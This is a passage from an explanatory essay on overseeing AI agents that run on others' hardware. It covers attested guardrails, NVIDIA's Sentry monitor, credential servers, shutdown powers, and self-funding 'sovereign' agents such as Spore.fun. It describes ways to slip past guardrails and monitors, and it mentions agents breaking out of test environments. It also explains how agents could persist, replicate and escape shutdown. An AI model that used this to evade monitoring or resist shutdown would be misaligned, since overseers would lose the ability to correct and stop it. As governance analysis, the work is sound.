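PAL\*M relies on Intel and NVIDIA chips in a machine that the adversary controls. Its threat model explicitly excludes physically swapped GPUs and devices attached to the memory connections. Chuang and colleagues forged TDX attestations using only a device attached to the memory connections.

### A guardrail that provably ran

The customer of somebody else's agent has a related problem. The developer may advertise a guardrail, a program that screens what the agent receives or produces, and then not run it. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, propose a way to prove that it ran:

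1. The developer puts an open-source guardrail in a wrapper program, through which all of the agent's inputs and outputs must pass.
2. A TEE loads and measures the wrapper. The developer then loads the private agent into it, which the measurement does not cover.
3. For each answer, the TEE signs a statement containing the wrapper's measurement and a hash of the question and answer.
4. The customer computes the expected measurement from the public code and compares both values.

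The developer can keep the agent's instructions secret, and the customer still learns that the answer passed through the stated guardrail.

Jin and colleagues tested this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's Nitro system. They altered the guardrail's code ten times, and the attestation and the answer a hundred times each. The customer's check caught every change. Writing answers and running the guardrail took 25% to 38% longer than without a TEE. Each attestation added another 98 milliseconds, so attesting every step of a 200-step run would add about 20 seconds. The server cost 19 cents an hour instead of one cent, because the protected area has to hold the entire software system in memory.

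These proofs don't show how accurate the guardrail is. One of the guardrails in the experiment was Llama Guard 3, a model that labels text as safe or unsafe. It caught 54% of the unsafe examples, and the ones it missed would pass with a valid proof that the guardrail had examined them. Of the alarms it raised, 41% were false. A second guardrail, which checks an answer's claims on the web, caught 81% of false answers, and 29% of its alarms were false.

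A malicious developer doesn't have to rely on such mistakes, because the guardrail's code is public and the developer can search in private for wording that it lets through. Jin and colleagues describe a financial news agent that defeats its guardrail this way and then shows customers the proof next to its bad advice. They warn developers not to advertise the system as proof of safety. They also suggest that customers ask for guardrails that researchers have tested thoroughly, since most users can't judge the code themselves.

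The agent may also get around the guardrail. The developer loads the agent after the measurement, so an agent that can run commands inside the protected area might alter the wrapper. Jin and colleagues suggest letting developers load only text, such as instructions for the model. That would work for a chatbot, but it excludes many agents that write and run programs. Those agents need a barrier between them and the monitor, like the one in Omega's design.

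Proof-of-guardrail relies on hardware controlled by Amazon, which is also the host. Jin and colleagues accept this because they treat the developer as the adversary. Their agent also sent its text to GPT-5.1 through an ordinary API outside the protected area. The customer can check that the wrapper contacts the genuine service, but has to trust that service with the text and the answer.

### Monitoring without reading everything

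Some of the interest in attested monitors comes from people who want governments to be able to verify limits on AI. Gloria Z assessed the idea in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (2026) during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. The assessment is not necessarily MIRI's position.

Gloria Z argues that safety does not require anyone to read everybody's conversations. A company could run its safety filters, access rules and logging inside the TEE with the model. An auditor would check the attestation and the published code to confirm that every request passes through the filters, without seeing any request. An overseer could use the same arrangement for an agent that handles medical files. A monitor inside the TEE would read the files, and the host and the overseer's staff would see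 only its alarms.

For this to work, the measurement has to include everything that affects the monitor. A setting that turns the filter off may be in a separate file that the measurement doesn't cover. A filter may also be installed but never run. Gloria Z considers such omissions perhaps the most likely way for such a system to fail, and they require no attack on the hardware. The security company Trail of Bits reviewed WhatsApp's private AI system and found that they were an important source of weaknesses.

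The larger gap is that an attestation describes only one virtual machine, not the whole computer. A host can run the monitored version for the auditor and a second virtual machine without the filters on the same computer, and neither machine can detect the other. Gloria Z calculates what this could mean for a treaty that limits computation. If a data centre has 10,000 GPUs that each perform 10^15 operations per second, and 1% of its capacity goes unreported, the hidden part performs 10^17 operations per second. It would take 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days, to reach 10^24 operations, a strict limit in a treaty that MIRI has proposed.

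For a single agent, the risk that the host will run an unmonitored copy depends mostly on who has the weights. If the weights are secret and the overseer's key server releases them only to approved software, the host can't run the same model in an unmonitored virtual machine. If the model is public, the host can copy the harness too and run its own unmonitored version. The official agent's reports would remain accurate, but the host could use the other agent to contact the same customers under the same name.

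Gloria Z lists several ways to look for unreported work. An auditor could compare declared jobs with a building's electricity use and network traffic, or recompute random samples. The auditor could also demand a calculation that a GPU can finish in time only if it already has the declared weights in memory. None of these methods yet puts a tight limit on hidden computation, and Gloria Z lists this as a problem with no settled design.

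The assessment finds today's TEEs "unacceptably vulnerable" to physical attacks, side channels and software bugs when the adversary is a national government, but regards these as faults that engineers can fix over time. It is less sure about having to trust the few companies that create the chips' keys. Gloria Z still encourages the work. Companies already sell private AI services that use TEEs, so they have their own reasons to make the technology easier to audit. This judgement seems fair for customers of a large cloud company, who face a weaker adversary than a state, but it is less reassuring for an overseer whose agent runs on a stranger's home computer.

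### A watchdog in the same building

Another approach is to run the monitor on a different processor from the agent. In September 2026, NVIDIA announced its Open Agent Safety Platform in response to the incidents in which agents had broken out of test environments. One part of the platform, OpenShell, is software that confines agents on the server's main processor and limits what they can reach. The other, Sentry, is a monitor that runs on BlueField-4, a separate processor that handles the server's network connection. The server's only path to the model runs through BlueField-4, so every prompt an agent sends the model must pass Sentry.

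A later post by NVIDIA (2026) explains how Sentry works. A gateway decrypts the agent's traffic and compares each request with written rules. Specialised AI models can also classify the messages to detect changes in the agent's behaviour. A separate component inspects the server's memory, and Sentry combines these findings with the network traffic so that it can refuse requests from programs that aren't on an approved list.

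BlueField-4 reads parts of the server's memory directly, without using the server's operating system. According to NVIDIA, it locates the data structures that describe running programs and compares the programs' hashes and behaviour with what the operator expects. An agent that has taken over the operating system can switch off a monitor running there, but NVIDIA says that it can't tamper with a monitor on BlueField-4. However, the agent might be able to falsify what the monitor finds, because the memory still belongs to the server. NVIDIA also says that Sentry can contain an agent within milliseconds, but this is how fast it acts after recognising a problem and doesn't show how many problems it recognises.

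NVIDIA describes Sentry as trustworthy even when the host isn't, but by "host" it means the server's main processor and its software. The company that owns the server normally also owns the BlueField-4 chip inside it, and NVIDIA promised service providers "full software-defined infrastructure control" when it launched the chip. A cloud company would therefore normally write Sentry's rules and receive its alarms.

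Sentry is a strong defense against an agent that misbehaves on an honest host's machine. It may make things worse if the host is dishonest, because it decrypts the agent's messages on hardware that the host administers. An overseer who rented whole servers could ask for control of BlueField-4, or for an attestation of the software on it, but would still need to know which rules were in force and whether the alarms reached anyone outside the host's company.

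Memory inspection also conflicts with confidential computing. A confidential virtual machine is designed to prevent other devices, including Sentry's watchdog, from reading its memory, so an overseer who hides the agent from the host will normally hide it from the watchdog too. If the agent's connections are encrypted all the way to their destination, the gateway can't read them either. The overseer then has to rely on a monitor inside the TEE, where a bug could expose the monitor to the agent.

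Companies can use OpenShell without Sentry, but it then runs on the server's main processor, where a dishonest owner can change it like any other software. In December 2026, NVIDIA listed IBM, Palantir and ServiceNow among the companies that had adopted OpenShell.

### Keeping the passwords at home

The overseer's own server is the only place in the table that the host doesn't physically control. The agent can run on the host's machine while the server holds the passwords and payment keys. To pay an invoice, the agent sends the server a request. The server checks it, contacts the bank itself and returns the result. NVIDIA recommends the same separation for agents in general. Giving an agent a password with narrow powers limits the harm, but keeping the password out of its reach protects better. NVIDIA also advises putting the check in the system that performs the action, so that nothing can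 bypass it.

A host that reads all of the agent's memory then finds no payment key to copy, but it can still send its own requests in the agent's name. The server can't tell from a request alone whether the model wrote it, because the host can copy any key in memory that the agent uses to identify itself. The server therefore has to limit what even a correct-looking request can do. Suppose it allows five payments a day of at most $200 each, and only to listed suppliers. The host can then misdirect at most $1,000 a day, and it can't pay itself unless it is on the list.

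These limits also stop several attacks that defeated replay. The server can reject the false account number from step 12 if it keeps its own list of suppliers' accounts. If the host restores a saved state and the agent requests the same payment again, the server finds the invoice number among the completed payments and refuses. Before making an unusually large payment, the server could replay the model's computation or ask a person. NVIDIA recommends human approval for high-impact changes to working systems, and permissions that expire soon after the task. In NVIDIA's scheme, signs of suspicious behaviour may reduce an agent's access, but a reassuring score never increases it.

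The server's log is the most reliable record the overseer can have, because the host can't edit it. But it covers only what reaches the server. If the agent reads a thousand confidential contracts on the host's disk, the log may contain only a single request to send a summary. It won't show whether the host copied the contracts or changed the summary before sending it.

The host can also block or delay requests. The server will detect that an expected report is late and can withdraw the agent's access until one arrives, but the lateness doesn't show whether the cause was sabotage or a broken cable. A delay can also do harm on its own, for example if the agent was supposed to cancel an order before a deadline.

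Moving the whole harness to the overseer's server and renting only inference closes more of these gaps. The host can still change the model's answers, but a forged answer has to pass the permission check, and the overseer can replay the inference from an input it knows is genuine. But the overseer must then run everything except inference on its own machines. An agent that compiles large programs or searches terabytes of data often needs to run near the data, which may be on the host's machines.

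An overseer can also run the harness in a TEE on the host's machine and keep the credentials on its own server. The TEE protects the contracts from the host's software. If somebody defeats the TEE and forges its attestation, the contracts no longer offer any protection, but the server still limits payments. The server cannot control a copy of the agent that has obtained passwords elsewhere.

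## Who can stop the agent?

An overseer that keeps the passwords on its own server can block an agent's payments, but the agent's program keeps running on the host's machine. Shutting the program down takes three powers that often belong to different people: the host can cut service, the overseer can order a stop, and someone must be able to confirm that no copy is still running.

The host can always cut service, even if it doesn't know what the agent is doing. It can do this against the overseer's wishes, as SpaceX could by reclaiming Colossus 1, or refuse to do it when the overseer asks. A TEE can't keep the machine on, because the host supplies the electricity, and it can't switch the machine off for a distant overseer.

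An order to stop the agent is a message, and on an ordinary machine the host can ignore it. In a TEE, developers can write the measured program to halt when it receives a signed order, but the host can still block the order. Developers can instead use a lease, which makes the program halt unless it keeps receiving fresh permission. If the host blocks the messages, the agent stops. A lease works only while the TEE is intact, and the program needs a clock that the host can't slow down.

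Confirming that no copy is running is the hardest of the three, because copying leaves no trace and an attestation covers only one virtual machine. A TEE also can't make the host delete its copies of the encrypted files.

The overseer may be able to make the host's encrypted weight files unreadable by destroying the key. For this to work, the overseer's key server must hold the only remaining copy of the key, and every virtual machine that received it must have shut down. Destroying the key doesn't help if somebody has already extracted the key or the weights.

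### What the overseer can withdraw

If an agent that pays a company's invoices starts behaving strangely and the host doesn't answer the phone, the overseer can still take away things the agent depends on.

| What the overseer withdraws | Who has to cooperate | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords and payment keys | The services that accept them | Work that needs no login, and accounts the overseer doesn't know about |
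| Money | The bank or payment company | Anything already paid for, and spending from a wallet whose key only the agent has |
| Access to a closed model | The model's provider | Ordinary programs the agent has started, and the same harness with another model |
| The key to encrypted weights | Nobody, if the overseer runs the key server | A copy that is already decrypted in memory |

None of these steps needs the host's help, and most take minutes, but they work only on things the overseer controls. If the agent uses an open model, for example, nobody can withdraw it. Hu and Rong (2026), in *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*, note that modified copies of such models are in circulation and nobody can recall them. If an agent had an open model, its own accounts and its own money, the overseer would have nothing to withdraw. Some developers have tried to build agents that nobody else can take over.

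### Giving an agent sole control of its accounts

Truth Terminal, a chatbot that became famous on the social network X, relied on a person to copy its posts onto the site. Followers couldn't tell whether that person had changed or invented any of them. In *Setting your pet rock free*, the AI company Nous Research describes an experiment it ran with members of Teleport/Flashbots, a blockchain group, to try to remove this doubt.

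The AI agent TEE_HEE ran in a confidential virtual machine on Intel's TDX and posted on X every 30 minutes. Only the program inside had the passwords to its X and email accounts and the key to its cryptocurrency wallet. The developers published the code so anyone could compare its measurement with the attestation.

TEE_HEE's developers temporarily gave up the ability to post as the agent, delete its posts or spend its money. After seven days, the program released the account passwords to them so that they could recover the account or give it to another agent. They could still stop the agent at any time because it ran on a single machine, and they wrote that "we can simply pull the power plug".

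The experiment doesn't fully prove that the agent acted without human interference, because its language model ran outside the TEE. The program sent its requests through OpenRouter, a service that passes them on to model providers, and Nous Research says it trusted OpenRouter to handle them faithfully. Anyone who controlled OpenRouter could have written every post without affecting the attestation. X could also have suspended the account. Since the TEE.fail attack, the agent would have sole control of its passwords only if nobody opened the server.

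### Spore.fun

Marvin Tong and the team behind Phala Network, a token-incentivized network that rents out TEEs, launched Spore.fun on 25 December 2024. They wanted agents to pay for their own computing and produce successors. Each agent had a language model, a memory, an X account and a cryptocurrency wallet. It issued a coin, promoted it on X and used the proceeds to pay for time on Phala's machines.

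An agent whose coin reached a total market value of $500,000 could produce offspring with slightly different settings. An agent that didn't reach that value within a set period, such as 14 days, had to destroy itself. The project's rules barred people from controlling an agent after launch.

For *Spore in the Wild*, Hu and Rong (2025) collected 17,214 posts that the original agent made between January and April 2025, traced transactions on the blockchain, and held two one-hour interviews with core developers. They counted two agents in the second generation, six in the third, four in the fourth and one in the fifth. By 18 May 2025, less than five months after the launch, all 13 had stopped running. Only the original agent remained, with a coin worth $1.1 million on paper and about $114,000 in its wallet.

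The developers had not expected much of what went wrong. Automated traders called snipers watched the wallets that funded new agents and bought up each new coin the moment it appeared, which ruined the launches. The developers wrote a patch, then replaced it when ordinary buyers complained. Other people repeated an insult to an agent until it entered the agent's memory and the agent began to use it.

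When a developer suggested letting the public help design the offspring of Adam and Eve, two agents with identical code, Adam rejected the idea and Eve welcomed it. Hu and Rong attribute the difference to the conversations in each agent's memory and to chance, not to any intention.

Phala advertises Spore.fun's agents as evolving "without human intervention". The case study describes considerable dependence on people and companies:

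- The developers repaired the launch process twice, and they had a "kill switch" that could end any agent.
- Traders provided the money. Interest in the coins depended on a speculative boom, and few buyers can have wanted anything the agents produced.
- X was the agents' main way of reaching buyers. It limited accounts to 2,400 posts a day, required a verified phone number from users of its developer tools, and could suspend bots it considered manipulative.
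- Phala's network supplied the machines.

According to *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025), holders of a parent agent's coin voted on the characteristics and purpose of its offspring.

### Does anyone answer for the agent?

In *Sovereign Agents* (February 2026), Hu and Rong draw a more pessimistic conclusion from Spore.fun and similar projects. They call an agent sovereign when no single party can shut it down. Sovereignty is a matter of degree and depends on where the agent runs rather than how intelligent it is. An agent on an ordinary cloud server can act independently, but the cloud company can still shut it down.

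Some argue that responsibility for a sovereign agent spreads across its suppliers until none can be held responsible. Each supplier has a reasonable excuse, but most can still do something about the agent.

| Supplier | Its excuse | What it can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Cable and internet companies | They carry encrypted traffic without reading it | Disconnect a customer |
| Blockchain operators | They must process every valid transaction | Very little alone |
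| Hosts | The TEE hides the program from them | Turn off the machine |
| Chip makers | They can't reach into a TEE from a distance | Revoke a machine's certificates, so that others stop trusting it |

The agent can't be held accountable either, because it is not a legal person that somebody could sue or fine. Hu and Rong compare this to the "problem of many hands" in large organisations, where so many people contribute to a decision that nobody is clearly to blame for it.

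A host that can't see inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) has a fair excuse for not knowing what an agent has done, but a weaker one for not stopping it. If a court or a victim notifies the host which machine the agent is running on, the host can no longer claim ignorance, and it can turn the machine off without reading anything inside the TEE.

Spore.fun is also a weaker example than *Sovereign Agents* suggests. The paper says that even the original developers could not terminate the agents, but the earlier case study, by the same two researchers, says they could terminate any of them at will. The developers may have given up that ability between the two papers, but the case study is probably more reliable on this point because it drew on interviews with them. If the case study is right, Spore.fun had known developers who could repair it and end it, and somebody who lost money on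 a coin would at least know whom to pursue.

*Is Decentralized AI Governable?* (Hu and Rong, May 2026) distinguishes cases where nobody can find a responsible person from cases where the responsible person can't stop the system. Its example of the second is Tornado Cash, a program on the Ethereum blockchain that hides who sent money to whom. In 2024 a court sentenced its co-founder Alexey Pertsev to more than five years in prison, but the program kept running. Sanctions sharply reduced its use, though, because intermediaries complied with them.

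An AI agent should be easier to stop than Tornado Cash, a small blockchain program that runs on thousands of computers, because a large language model needs a GPU that somebody has to power and pay for. The agent's wallet can remain on the blockchain, though. Hu and Fangting (2026) point out in *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, a work of speculative design, that such an agent can only go bankrupt. It freezes when its money runs out, and it could resume decades later if anybody paid. They expect people to try to control the agent through the services around it, such as websites that stop listing it and companies that freeze its digital currency. These measures could isolate an agent, but they wouldn't confirm that it was gone.

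### Can an agent pay its own way?

An agent that earns its own money doesn't need a sponsor, so the overseer can't stop it by cutting off funds. Qu, Zhao and colleagues argue in *Self-Sovereign Agent* (April 2026) that such agents are "a near-term possibility", and they describe four levels of independence.

| Level | What the agent can do | How others can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Use tools at a sponsor's expense | Shut down the program or revoke its credentials |
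| 2 | Cover its own costs on one host | Have the host shut it down |
| 3 | Keep copies running on several hosts | Remove copies faster than new ones appear |
| 4 | Change its methods when something blocks it | Remove copies as before, while its behaviour keeps changing |

An agent reaches the second level when its expected income at least covers its costs, including inference, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. Qu and colleagues cite a report of an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, and a model that costs about a dollar an hour to run in some configurations. At that price, a week of continuous running costs about $168, which would leave the blogging agent about $32 for everything else. So breaking even is conceivable, but the two figures come from different systems, and one week's income doesn't show that a website will keep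 paying for thousands of automated posts.

The evidence on freelance work looks worse, but it is older. In the Remote Labor Index, an October 2025 test built from real freelance projects, leading agents completed 2.5% of projects to an acceptable standard. At that rate, an agent paid only for accepted work would have to cover the cost of 40 attempts with each payment, compared with four at a 25% success rate. Agents have improved a great deal since that test, so the 2.5% is a poor guide to what they could earn now.

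Dependence on outside services is a more lasting obstacle. Qu and colleagues note that most existing projects rely on one source of income, usually a meme coin, and that a change in a platform's rules can end that income. Truth Terminal's best-known income was $50,000 in Bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen, and few agents can expect such a gift. Spore.fun's agents produced successors, but all of them ran on Phala's network.

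Qu and colleagues accept that no fully self-sovereign agent exists yet, but they argue that an agent needs to be profitable only in a narrow field, or only some of the time. They also argue that control by cloud companies and governments would affect how common such agents are, not whether they exist, and that even a few could do serious harm, as early malware did.

Someone seems close to building an agent that covers its costs on one host, if nobody has already. There is much less evidence that agents can survive a determined effort to remove them. Making these agents less common would help a lot, even if a few kept running.

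Whether an agent keeps spreading depends partly on how quickly hosts remove its copies. Suppose each copy leads to one new copy every ten days on average. If hosts remove each copy after five days, it leaves an average of half a successor, and the agent dies out. If they take 20 days, each copy leaves an average of two successors, and the number of copies grows.

### Rules for companies that sell computing

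Several proposals would make hosts identify their customers, as banks must. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities. *Proposed requirements to mitigate risks posed by malicious use* explains that the rule would also cover foreign resellers and let the government restrict access for people who use cloud services for cyberattacks. A March 2025 copy of AGORA, a database of AI policies, lists the rule as not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*.

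In December 2026, cloud companies apparently still had no general duty to screen customers who develop AI on their machines and report suspicious behaviour. The News International's *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers* (2026) reported on 8 December that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, would renew his call for the government to impose one. Two members of Congress introduced a weaker measure, the Cloud Security Act, in June. According to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026), it would allow cloud companies to report suspected misuse voluntarily.

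Export law already imposes some duties. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a US rule that took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies that are based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule aims to stop customers from using data centres in third countries to get around limits on buying chips. The law firm Baker McKenzie also describes licence conditions that require the chips' recipient to screen its customers and prevent unauthorised remote access.

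These measures mainly concern foreign rivals and cyberattacks. A data centre may learn where a large customer has its headquarters, but it can't infer from that whether the customer can control its agent. One rented GPU running a single agent probably wouldn't count as significant computing power. None of the measures requires a host to shut down an agent when its overseer or a victim asks.

The European Union's Digital Services Act is a partial model for a duty to act on notice. A hosting company that learns of illegal content and doesn't act quickly can lose its protection from liability. But this rule applies to information that customers store, and it is unclear how far it extends to the actions of a running agent.

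Identity checks reduce privacy because they create records of who rents which machine, and those records can leak. But they don't require the host to read a customer's data, since a host can know who pays for a TEE without seeing inside it. A duty to report suspicious behaviour would demand more of the host. Because a host can see little of a TEE's activity besides payments and network traffic, it might respond to such a duty by refusing to offer TEEs, and honest customers would lose their protection from the host.

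Checks would also shut out people without accepted documents and burden small hosts more than large ones. Many token-incentivized networks exist so that anyone can rent a computer without permission. Hu and Rong acknowledge in *Sovereign Agents* that the features that weaken accountability also protect people from censorship and surveillance. If hosts had a duty to act on notice, a competitor could send a false complaint about an agent that the host can't inspect. Requiring a court order would prevent most such abuse but slow removal.

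Enforcement would be uneven. A government can inspect a large cloud company much more easily than thousands of home computers, and customers can move abroad, as Bitcoin miners did after China banned mining in 2021. Customers can also give false names. In Hu and Fangting's scenario, an agent responds to a rule that every agent must have a human owner by inventing one. Rules for hosts would probably work best on agents that need large servers, because few companies have them. The rules would do much less to control small open models, some of which run on a desktop Mac.

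Some proposals don't depend on hosts. Qu and colleagues suggest that courts could treat an agent as a limited legal entity, freeze or seize its funds, and require it to carry insurance. They warn that full legal personhood could shield the people who deployed the agent, so those people should remain liable too. A court would still need help from whoever holds the funds, which it won't get if the only key to them is inside a TEE.

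In *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*, Hu and Rong propose building limits into the networks, such as caps on the resources an agent can use and interfaces that reveal what it is doing. These limits would apply even if nobody could find the agent's owner. But whoever wrote the limits would gain power over every user of the network, so Hu and Rong want the people affected to be able to see and contest them. The networks would also have to adopt the limits, and many of their operators set out to build systems that no authority could control.
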